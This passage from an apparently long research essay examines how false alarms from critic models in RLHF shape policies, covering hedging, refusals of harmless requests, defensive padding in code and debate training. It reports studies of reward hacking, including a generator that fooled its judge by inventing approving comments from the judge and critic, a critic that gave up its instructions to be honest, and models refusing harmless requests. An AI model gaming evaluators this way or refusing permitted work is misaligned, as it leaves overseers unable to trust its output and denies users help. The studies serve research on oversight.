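The policy can change the format, language and approach of its answer, but not the subject, which the user chooses. If a checker rejects every answer to a geometry problem, all the answers in the group earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem, however often it comes up. Egashira and colleagues argue that training on a subject where this happens can at best leave the policy on a plateau. It keeps the skill it had, plus whatever carries over from other subjects.

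Xu and colleagues measured a partial version of this. Early in training, their rule-based checker found no correct answer to half of the problems. Two model judges, which the researchers used as a more accurate check, found none for only 35%. On the 15% of problems where the two checks differed, the policy had succeeded at least once and learned nothing from it. Checker failures also tend to cluster, which can leave the policy with no accepted answer to learn from. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between failures on answers to the same problem, though some of that may reflect how hard the problem is.

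The effect shows up in the final scores. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up better when a small model rechecked the rejected answers, as noted earlier. Nearly all of that gain came from one of four benchmarks, a set of 250 problems with answers that are hard to check:

| Training | Hard-to-check problems | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, false rejections repaired | 68.7% | 73.4% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 58.6% | 72.4% |
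| Only problems with easily checked answers | 53.0% | 72.6% |

A model judge graded the hard-to-check set, so the 10-point loss doesn't come only from the same checker rejecting the same formats again. The policy learned less about the kind of problem on which it kept losing reward. Leaving such problems out of training, as developers often do, was even worse.

Comparing two outputs offers some protection, since a flaw the critic invents in every geometry answer counts equally against both. But if raters score answers one at a time and believe the critic every time, all geometry answers get the same low score. Those scores give a reward model no signal for telling a good proof from a bad one.

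## Does the policy learn to hedge, or to say less?

A policy that can't avoid a subject can still make weaker claims about it. If an answer gives the year a bridge opened, a critic can falsely report that the year is wrong. "Probably the early 1930s" gives the critic less to dispute, and "the bridge has a long history" gives it almost nothing.

Whether such hedging increases the policy's reward depends on the reward for a hedged answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a definite answer is correct 90% of the time. It gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and the raters accept it, and 0 otherwise. A hedged answer always gets 0.7, because raters find it less useful but can't fault it. If the raters reject a share f of correct definite answers, a definite answer gets 0.9 × (1 − f) on average, which is less than 0.7 once f exceeds about 22%.

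Hedging isn't always a mistake, though. A policy that is only 60% sure should hedge here even with perfect raters, because 0.6 is less than 0.7. The more useful number is therefore the confidence above which a definite answer pays. If a hedged answer earns h and raters accept a share g of flawed definite answers, it is

threshold = (h − g) / (1 − f − g),

where the bottom of the fraction is Youden's J. With h = 0.7, the invented raters from earlier give these thresholds:

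| Raters | Correct answers rejected (f) | Flawed answers accepted (g) | Confidence above which a definite answer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Working alone | 3% | 60% | 27% |
| Working with the critic | 8% | 37% | 60% |
| Many false alarms, no missed flaws | 22% | 0% | 90% |

The critic makes the policy more cautious, which is an improvement here. Raters working alone miss so many flaws that the policy does best by bluffing whenever it is more than 27% sure. False alarms push that threshold above the sensible 70% only if the false-rejection rate (f) is more than about 43% of the share of flawed answers that get through (g). With g at 37%, f would have to exceed about 16%.

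False-positive critiques also give the policy a reason to say less, even when everything it could say is true. Suppose the critic wrongly flags 2% of true claims, and raters believe the critic and reject any answer with a flagged claim. An answer with 30 true claims then has a 55% chance of avoiding rejection, compared with 75% for an answer with 14.

### The pressure to sound sure

There is also strong, well-documented pressure in the other direction. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had some crowdworkers look for errors in model outputs while others rated the outputs' overall quality. Hidden instructions had told the models to answer either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". The researchers also carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves.

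The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers apparently had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hedging can therefore lead raters to report errors that aren't there, even without a critic. Assertiveness also correlated with quality ratings (0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assured. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings more than any other error did.

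Reward models show a similar preference. All those tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) favoured responses that stated high confidence, some much more than others. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes three cases in which its reward models confidently preferred a sophisticated but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. The policies appear to have learned the same preference. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families preferred phrases that weaken a claim, while their RLHF-trained counterparts preferred phrases that strengthen it.

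Those models are old, but the problem remains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that the technical report on Kimi K2, a model from 2025, leaves finer handling of calibrated uncertainty to future work. A policy can also become overconfident when its judge scores general quality. In an experiment described below, training Qwen3-8B on a model judge's quality ratings raised the share of false claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%.

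Benchmarks also encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so always guessing is the best way to score well on them. This corresponds to h = 0 in the formula above. If flawed answers also earn nothing, a definite answer earns q × (1 − f), where q is the chance that it is correct, and this is more than zero for any false-alarm rate below 100%. So when declining earns nothing, false alarms can't train a policy to decline and can only change which definite answer it gives.

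Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it needs to be. If the instructions set a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Answering with confidence q then earns

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is above t. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a target of 50%, and a penalty of 9 to a target of 90%. The hedge worth 0.7 in the invented example is the same rule with t = 0.7, up to a change of scale. False alarms and missed flaws both shift the real target away from the stated one.

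### Policies trained against fact-checkers

Which pressure is stronger is partly an empirical question. The closest experiments train a policy against an automatic fact-checker. No human rates the answers during training, so these experiments test only how the reward affects the policy. The checkers also catch many real errors, and none of the experiments varied the false-alarm rate to isolate its effect.

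At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer open-ended factual questions. Their checker, VeriScore, uses language models to split an answer into separate claims and to test each one against Google results. The simplest reward was roughly the share of claims that the search results supported. Other versions added a bonus for the number of supported claims or for beating the original model's answer in a model judge's opinion. These are averages over six benchmarks, with GPT-4o judging the final comparison:

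| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share supported, plus detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, plus relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Accuracy per claim rose sharply in every version. The number of claims fell only from about 46 to 40 under the simplest reward, and the number of supported claims rose. This is surprising because, according to the paper's introduction, rewarding accuracy alone leads to much shorter answers.

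The exact formula may explain the discrepancy. The reward was F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T the total. The 1 prevents division by zero, but it also means that a single supported claim earns only 0.5, while 30 supported claims earn 0.97. Training on this reward therefore discourages a policy from shrinking its answers to one safe sentence.

A policy can avoid risky claims without writing any less, by filling its answers with less relevant facts. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then recited facts about immigration law. Rewarding extra detail made this worse, because general facts are easy to supply and easy to support.

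*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a harsher reward. A model compared the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gave the answer 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the policy did say less. Qwen3-8B's biographies went from 30.0 claims on average to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in wrong claims.

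The researchers also trained the same model with VeriScore. Its answers became vaguer and more superficial, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judge compares answers to general requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score fell only to 53.9. False alarms may account for part of this difference. VeriScore marks a claim as unsupported when its search finds no evidence for it, so a true but obscure detail can count against the answer. The all-or-nothing checker penalized an answer only when it found a contradiction, so missing evidence alone didn't lower the reward.

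But the all-or-nothing reward also has a loophole. An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns 1, so h = 1 in the earlier formula and no definite answer can earn more. The KL penalty was the main thing that kept the policy from declining every question. When the researchers set it to 0.001 in one test, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling it prevented this. They also stopped training whenever a general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the published models don't show the worst this reward could do.

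In a follow-up, *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found more modest benefits. They tried both rewards on several models and scored them on a combination of accuracy and the number of supported claims. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward, while Qwen3-8B stayed between 65 and 66. Training the models to either answer or abstain lowered the scores to 30.2 for Qwen3-8B and 24.2 for Llama, because a long answer usually contains something worth keeping.

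Luo and colleagues instead trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer based on the reliable ones. Qwen3-8B reached 69.1 this way, and 70.6 after further training with a stronger model's guidance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem by rewarding models for covering the relevant facts as well as for being truthful.

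### Telling calibration from hedging

A policy that says "I'm not sure" when it is likely to be wrong is calibrated, and that is useful. A policy that says it regardless of its chance of being wrong has only learned a phrase that protects its reward. The two can look identical in any single answer, but a simple test separates them:

1. Collect questions with known answers and record which ones the policy hedges on or declines.
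2. Ask the same questions again, this time requiring a definite answer.
3. Compare its accuracy on the two groups.

If the policy is calibrated, it is much less accurate on the questions it hedged on than on the others. If its accuracy is the same on both, its hedges don't indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong.

The results in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* allow a rough version of this test. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the time and got 40.2% of the remaining questions right, or 18.0% of all questions. When it had to answer every question, it got 20.6% right. If the change of instructions didn't affect its other answers, the extra 2.6 points came from the questions it had previously declined, and it got only about 5% of those right. The gap between 40% and 5% is strong evidence of calibration. If anything, the policy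 still declined too rarely, since most of the answers it gave were wrong.

A policy can pass this test overall and still have learned to hedge on particular topics to avoid criticism. Suppose it answers 90% of geography questions and 90% of drug-dose questions correctly when it has to give a definite answer, but the critic often invented errors in doses during training. If the policy now hedges on 10% of the geography questions and 40% of the dose questions, a difference in accuracy can't explain the gap. Detecting this kind of hedging requires comparing groups of questions that the policy answers equally accurately, one with the suspected trigger and one without.

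For long answers, the equivalent check is whether the dropped claims were true or false. If the policy dropped mostly false claims, as in the biographies, it has become more selective. If it dropped true and false claims in the same proportion, its answers have only become shorter. A reader should also check that what remains answers the question, because the Leon Wildes answer would otherwise pass.

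Current models often hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research which found that models use little hedging language and use it inconsistently. In one of the reviewed studies, models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Fine-tuning can make hedges better match a model's real uncertainty, so developers don't have to choose between overconfidence and hedging everything.

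### Refusing harmless requests

The best-documented case of excess caution learned from labels is models refusing harmless requests. Anthropic's early RLHF models often responded to sensitive topics with canned replies such as "I can't answer that". Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) says the crowdworkers' preference data "likely caused" the reward models to reward evasiveness. Anthropic later told crowdworkers to choose the more thoughtful of two equally harmless responses. A policy trained on the judgments of a model guided by written principles was almost never evasive.

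Those labels weren't necessarily false alarms. A crowdworker who prefers a refusal to a frank answer about a sensitive topic may be right that the refusal is safer but give too little weight to how useless it is. That is closer to overweighting a minor flaw than to inventing one.

If false alarms did tilt the reward toward refusal, a policy would probably learn to refuse more. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a reward deliberately skewed toward refusing. A large model judged that 42.6% of the smallest policy's outputs exploited the reward. The rate was 48.1% when the inputs were ambiguous, and refusals were also more frequent on those inputs. A policy 16 times as large exploited the reward much less often (18.3%), but more than half of its outputs were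 worse than before this training. When the reward also compared answers with reference answers, the smallest policy's exploitation rate fell to 25.5%.

But a policy can learn to refuse too often without any false positives in its training labels. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 refusals of harmful requests. The safety data didn't label any harmless request as harmful, yet the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B complied with only about 40% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and said it couldn't help with anything that might cause harm.

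Kim and Kim traced much of this to the stock apology at the start of each refusal. When they removed it and kept only the explanation, compliance rose to 71% on one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and 60% on another. When the explanations also named the specific harm, compliance reached 80% and 72%. The model still complied with no more than 6% of the harmful requests on either of two standard tests. A model judge scored the replies, and its scores agreed well with human checks. The model seems to have learned from the apology to react to alarming words. The calibration test would expose this, because a balloon is no more dangerous than other party supplies.

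Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a mechanism. For a harmless request x, they define the refusal margin

m(x) = log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x).

Training moves a model's parameters along the gradient, the direction that makes the desired responses more likely. The gradients from harmful requests resemble one another, so they add up. They are also more similar to the gradient for refusing a harmless look-alike than to the gradient for helping with it. Each step toward refusing bomb-making requests therefore also raises m for the balloon, and this can happen even when the training data include the balloon with a helpful answer.

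In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a safety judge confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one. Rewards based on its confident verdicts would therefore contain missed harms but no false alarms. Other judges may err differently, and less confident errors could still matter. False alarms may cause excess refusal, but none of these experiments shows that they are the main cause, and correct labels alone can produce a great deal of it.

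### How much current models guess

Developers' models differ enormously in how often they guess when they don't know, so false alarms and other training errors can't have pushed them all toward caution. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with factual questions on more than 40 topics. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a confidence target of 50%.

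The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. On a later list, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, has the highest accuracy on that list, 67%, and a net score of 43. It therefore got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined about 9%, which means it guessed on nearly three-quarters of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

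The test covers only finished models, so these rates don't show what caused them. A developer could lower the rate by rewarding the model for declining, by including examples of "I don't know" in the fine-tuning data, or by using an overcautious critic. A low rate also doesn't prove good calibration, since a model that declined every question would score 0%, and even one as small as MiniCPM5-1B could come close by declining nearly all of them.

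## Does the policy learn to pad its answers with defences?

Hedging weakens a claim, but a policy can also leave the claim at full strength and build defences around it. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. "Ten minutes" would do. A padded answer adds that this assumes a large hen's egg straight from the fridge, that quail and goose eggs need different times, that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, and that some cooks start with cold water, which also works. All of it is true, and all of it answers objections that nobody raised. (In debate training the policy gets a turn to reply to its critic, so there a rebuttal is part of the task.)

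In code, the same habit would produce checks for conditions that can't occur, handlers that catch every possible error, and silent fallbacks, which return a made-up value instead of reporting a failure. Models clearly write such code, but it is much less clear that critics are the reason.

### A function written for its critic

Suppose the next task builds on the earlier one. The function must return the average of the last n temperature readings in a list, where n is again at least 1 and no larger than the length of the list. This is enough:

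```python
def recent_average(readings, n):
    return sum(readings[-n:]) / n
```

The critic reports that the function crashes when the list is empty or missing, although the task rules out both. After enough low ratings for this sort of thing, a policy might write this instead:

```python
def recent_average(readings, n):
    if readings is None or not isinstance(readings, list):
        return 0.0
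    if len(readings) == 0 or n <= 0:
        return 0.0
    try:
        recent = readings[-n:]
        return sum(recent) / len(recent)
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

Both functions return the same number on every input the task allows, so both will pass any test limited to those inputs. The second uses nine lines where one would do, and whoever maintains it has to wonder whether data can be missing. It causes a worse problem when something else breaks. If a faulty sensor stores one reading as the text "21.5", the first function stops with an error about adding a number to a string. The second returns 0.0, a believable temperature, so the heating comes on.

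As in the earlier example, the type check also rejects a tuple of good data. The defensive programming instructions in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) warn that a check that rejects a valid case "is a new bug". They also tell the agent that hidden tests will probe unusual inputs, so an agent can have a reason to write defensively even without a critic.

Some defences are worth having. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested 11 models on real changes to open-source projects. On average, the agents resolved 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% when they also had to anticipate defects that the task didn't mention. The benchmark doesn't penalise unnecessary checks, so an agent could improve its score by guarding against everything.

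### Paying to look good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of this kind of waste. They study RLHF in which the evaluator sees only part of what the policy did and has to guess the rest. Let J be the average true value of a policy's behaviour and J_obs the average value that the evaluator believes it has. In each episode the evaluator may overestimate the value or underestimate it. With E⁺ and E⁻ as the average sizes of these two errors,

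J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training on the evaluator's judgments raises J_obs. A policy shows *overjustification*, compared with a reference policy, if it reduces the evaluator's undue pessimism (a lower E⁻) but also has a lower J. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

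The counterpart to this failure is *deceptive inflation*, in which E⁺ and J_obs both rise. At least one of the two failures must occur whenever training picks a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. J_obs has then risen while J has fallen, so by the equation, E⁺ must have risen or E⁻ must have fallen.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful quiet installation leaves no trace in the log, so the evaluator can't distinguish it from no attempt. A verbose installation leaves proof in the log, but the log is long and the evaluator would rather not read it. NumPy is worth 5, a failed attempt has a penalty of 1, and I have set the penalty for the long log at 1 and the chance of success at 90%. "Trust" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a successful quiet installation when the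 log doesn't mention NumPy.

| The agent's choice | True value | Apparent value at 50% trust | Apparent value at 80% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 4.4 | 2.15 | 3.5 |
| Install verbosely | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

At 50% trust, training selects the verbose installation, which loses 0.9 of true value to address a suspicion of failure that is wrong whenever the quiet installation succeeds. Above 70% trust, it selects skipping the installation, because an evaluator who assumes success rewards the policy even when it installs nothing. Training does not select the quiet installation at any level of trust. Lang and colleagues ran this example with a simulated evaluator, and the policy's choices mostly switched where the theory predicted. They did not train a language model or use human raters.

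A critic's false alarm can make the rater distrust the plain version. Suppose the one-line average has a true value of 10 and the padded version 8. The critic falsely reports that the one-line version crashes, and the rater gives the report a 40% chance of being right. If a crashing function has a value of 0, the rater now values the one-line version at 6 and prefers the padded one. Switching to the padded version reduces the underestimation error from 4 to 0 but lowers the true value from 10 to 8, which meets the definition of overjustification. If the rater also misses the silent fallback and values the padded version at 10, the switch is deceptive inflation as well, and even the slightest suspicion of the one-line version is enough to make the rater prefer the padded one.

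But the critic won't attack the plain version every time. If it attacks in 20% of cases, and raters then see a 40% chance that the function is flawed, their average suspicion is 8% and they value the plain version at 9.2 rather than 10. They will prefer the padded version only if the padding seems to reduce the function's value by less than 8%. We should therefore expect the first defences to spread to be those that do little harm or whose harm raters don't notice.

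The remedy suggested in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) doesn't carry over to critics. In Lang and colleagues' setting, the reward model sees everything but the evaluator sees only part of it, so the remedy would show the reward model only what the evaluator saw. A rater who believes the critic's false claim of a crash has seen the whole function, so hiding part of it from the reward model wouldn't remove the mistake.

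### How much of it do models write?

Programmers noticed the habit before anyone measured it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote that language models had become "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors a program raises when something goes wrong. He blamed reinforcement learning but said he didn't know what the labs were doing. One reply described models that insert fake values so that a function can never fail. In LeadDev, a trade publication, Harding of the code-analytics company GitClear says that AI tends to write code that "won't be labeled as a defect", which leads it to catch errors silently. A policy trained on false alarms would learn very similar behaviour, but Harding and Karpathy are only giving their impressions, as a vendor and a user.

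In *Good Software Doesn't Double Check*, the developer boristhebrave (2026) suggests a different cause. Agents concentrate on the immediate problem, and some users paste in one error message after another, so each error gets its own patch. This produces the same pile of type checks, retries and tests of things that are always true.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. They counted a line as verbose if it duplicated other code or matched one of 137 wasteful patterns. By this measure, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source projects, and verbosity rose during 75.5% of the runs. Asking for good code cut the initial verbosity by up to a third but didn't slow its growth. Needless checks for empty lists are only part of this measure, though, and copied code counts just as much.

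*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures defensive padding most directly, using 200 pairs of programming tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by one fact, which determines whether a precaution is needed. For example, the code may show that two processes never write to a file at the same time. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, even when the deciding fact was available. A model judge identified the precautions, and its labels matched human labels 96.5% of the time.

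Some of the pairs concern failures that cannot happen, so they are the closest match to an imaginary crash. On these pairs, the agents took precautions in 39.2% of runs without the decisive fact and still did so in 30.2% of runs with it. Together with the 14.8% above, this suggests that agents often guard against the wrong things. Training them only to add fewer or more guards wouldn't fix that.

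Tests rarely catch unnecessary precautions, since 92.7% of the runs that contained them still passed. Twenty experienced developers rated a sample of passing runs without knowing which ones the judge had marked. They would have accepted 38% of the runs with unnecessary precautions as they stood, compared with 78% of the others. No critic had told them that the leaner version crashes. So careful raters don't reward this kind of padding by default, and a false alarm would have to overcome their dislike of it.

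### Does reward produce the habit?

If reward depends only on passing tests, defensive work should neither spread nor disappear. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked this with a 4-billion-parameter model in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*. They use "over-defence" mostly to mean rerunning tests and adding checks during the work, not guards in the finished code. Runs with excess checking succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% for other runs. The excess usually began at what they call a silent fork, a point where the agent would succeed whether it submitted its work or tested it again. A reward for success can't favour either choice there, because both earn it.

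The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on a reward that required both success and no excess checking. After 12 rounds, excess checking was as common as before. On tasks that left the amount of checking to the agent, 71% of the groups had the same reward for every attempt, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. Preference pairs worked better. The researchers found the point where a run first became excessive, paired the model's action there with a leaner one, and trained on these pairs with a form of DPO. This reduced excess checking from 70.3% to 58.9% of runs, while pairs placed at random points reduced it only to 67.7%.

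This matters for critics because preference labels are comparisons of the same kind. They can reduce a defensive habit that a reward for success doesn't change, and labels that favoured the more defensive option could presumably strengthen it. The pairs need to discourage too few checks as well as too many. In an earlier round, pairs that only discouraged excess led the model to skip required checks, and the share of tasks it completed properly fell from 99% to 70% on one set.

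Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, came closest to an experiment on reward and defensive code in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents about who prefers which coding style. In one version, the automatic grader used in training scores code higher if it catches errors and returns a fallback, while users prefer code that fails at once. The other version reverses these preferences. The difference between the two copies' code shows whether the model follows the grader or the users.

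They did this with four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, before any safety training. Later checkpoints followed the supposed grader's style more, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The published trend averages error handling with two other features, quotation marks and a way of building lists. The result shows that a model can adopt a style because it believes the style earns reward. The experiment involved no critic, and it doesn't show that any real grader rewards fallbacks.

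### Length without a critic

Ordinary preference training can produce long answers, so length alone doesn't show that critics had any effect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, particularly length, as the most common form of reward hacking. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brings to chat models.

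Reward models no longer always favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether they prefer correct answers to school mathematics problems over wrong ones. An older model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one but only 49.5% when it was the concise one. Four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise. One of them, Skywork-Qwen-8B, chose it 84.9% of the time when it was concise and 71.0% when it was wordy. A policy trained with a model like that gets less reward for rambling, so persistent padding would need some other explanation.

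The training algorithm can add length by itself. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's update by its number of tokens, so a long rejected answer is penalised less per token than a short one. *R²PO* (2026) reports that wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens under GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212. The same could happen to correct answers that are falsely rejected. The rejected answer in an earlier example had an advantage of −1.29, which comes to −0.0129 per token if it is 100 tokens long and −0.0043 if it is 300. False alarms might therefore lengthen correct answers even if the extra text contains no defences.

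In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code. He considers it plausible that reward models' tendency to score longer answers higher and GRPO's bias both make code more verbose, but notes that the research on these biases did not examine code quality directly.

A comparison has to hold length constant to isolate the critic's effect. Researchers could start with correct functions that the critic is known to flag wrongly and write two longer versions of each. One adds a guard against the imaginary fault, and the other adds the same amount of unrelated code. One group of raters compares the two versions unaided, while another also sees the critic's reports. A preference for longer code would help both versions equally. If raters favour the guarded version only when they see the reports, the false alarm is responsible.

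Testing whether the effect carries over to a policy would take three training runs with the same prompts, number of labels and KL penalty. Raters would have no critic in the first run, the ordinary critic in the second, and a critic whose false alarms the researchers had removed in the third. The difference between the second and third policies would measure the effect of the false alarms. Researchers would count guards against impossible conditions, because a word count would also include unrelated differences in length.

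### A critic might teach brevity instead

Extra lines of code, like extra claims in a factual answer, give the critic more to flag. The padded average has eight more lines than the plain one. Suppose the critic falsely flags the plain version 20% of the time, and the padding removes that complaint but gives each added line a 2% chance of drawing a new one. The padded version then gets a false complaint 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15% of the time, so padding lowers the risk. With a 3% chance per line, the figure is 22%, and the plain version is safer. The break-even point is about 2.8% per line. A critic that keeps raising the same false complaint should therefore teach the policy to add the guard that prevents it, whereas a critic that raises false complaints about all kinds of code should teach it to write less.

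There is some evidence for the second outcome, though none of it involves human raters with a critic. The all-or-nothing fact-checking reward described earlier more than halved the number of claims in a model's biographies. Kadam found reports of policies that wrote trivial code when the reward was a single automatic quality score. In his own tests, merely asking models for higher quality raised the number of issues that a code analyser reported, possibly because the models wrote more code, which gave the analyser more to flag.

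An answer can also be too brief, because some added explanation helps the rater. The one-line function could include a comment that n never exceeds the length of the list, so the slice always contains n readings. A rater could read it in a few seconds and dismiss the critic's report without running anything. Lang and colleagues count behaviour that lowers the evaluator's underestimation as overjustification only if it also lowers true value, and the comment hardly does.

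The same comment would mislead a reader if the function below it did crash. In the fact-checking experiments, explanations persuaded people whether or not the explanations were right, so a policy can earn reward for a reassuring comment as easily as for an accurate one. Researchers could test whether such comments help by showing raters correct and faulty functions with and without them. Useful comments would make raters more accurate on both kinds of function, while comments that only reassure would make them more lenient on both.

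## What happens when the critic is trained to win the argument?

Researchers can test whether false alarms change a policy by training one on verdicts that a fault-finding critic has influenced, using tasks with known answers. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, with a model judge in place of the human rater. In most of them, the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the answer, whether or not the answer is correct, so it has an even stronger incentive to invent flaws than a critic like CriticGPT.

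The most thorough of these experiments comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.) The same model wrote solutions as the generator and attacked them as the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge was not trained during the experiment. It could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself, and the generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

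The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the rest, so a six-to-two vote for the generator gave them 0.75 and 0.25. Researchers call this kind of contest "debate". When the solution is correct, the critic gets a reward only if the judge makes mistakes. If conceding wins the critic 2% of the votes and claiming a nonexistent flaw wins it 15%, it should claim a flaw every time, since there is no penalty for failing to convince the judge.

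### A small gain that lasted

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas without one it fell while the generator's reward kept rising. This stability matters more than two extra points of peak accuracy, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of it may come from gentler training, though, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for the generator.

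Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or the absent critic. In one wrong solution, to a problem about the order in which a secretary types nine letters, it made up approving comments from both and added "Easy win," and the judge accepted the answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a starker case, in which Qwen3 models trained on their own verdicts about school mathematics. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

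Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. It is closely related to Youden's J:

MCC = J · s/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts and s is that of true correctness. J/σ also sets the pace of learning in the GRPO formula given earlier. The MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone and held up for much longer with a critic, which fits the accuracy results.

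But a steady MCC doesn't show how many correct answers the judge rejected. Suppose 75% of answers are correct. A judge that rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 50% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.53, and so does a judge that rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 22% of wrong ones. A critic could turn the first judge into the second, quadrupling the false rejections, without changing the MCC.

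### An instruction to be honest

In most runs, the critic's instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" by confirming correct solutions, pointing out only flaws that changed the answer, and regarding misleading the judge as a failure. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward had overridden the instructions to be honest. A second set of instructions, to present the strongest evidence against every solution and never endorse one, produced the same behaviour.

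The trained critic pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also nitpicked the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. The nitpicks won a few votes but rarely a majority. The critic's bluffs probably didn't come from an inability to judge solutions, since the same kind of model learned to do so reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct judgments in a separate test.

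These results depend on a limit of 50 to 150 words per critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew long and won almost every exchange because the judge was biased toward longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, say that accuracy would then collapse. A generator that always loses learns nothing, but that would explain only why accuracy stopped improving, not why it fell. Another possible cause is that the two roles share one set of weights and the critic's training interferes with the generator's.

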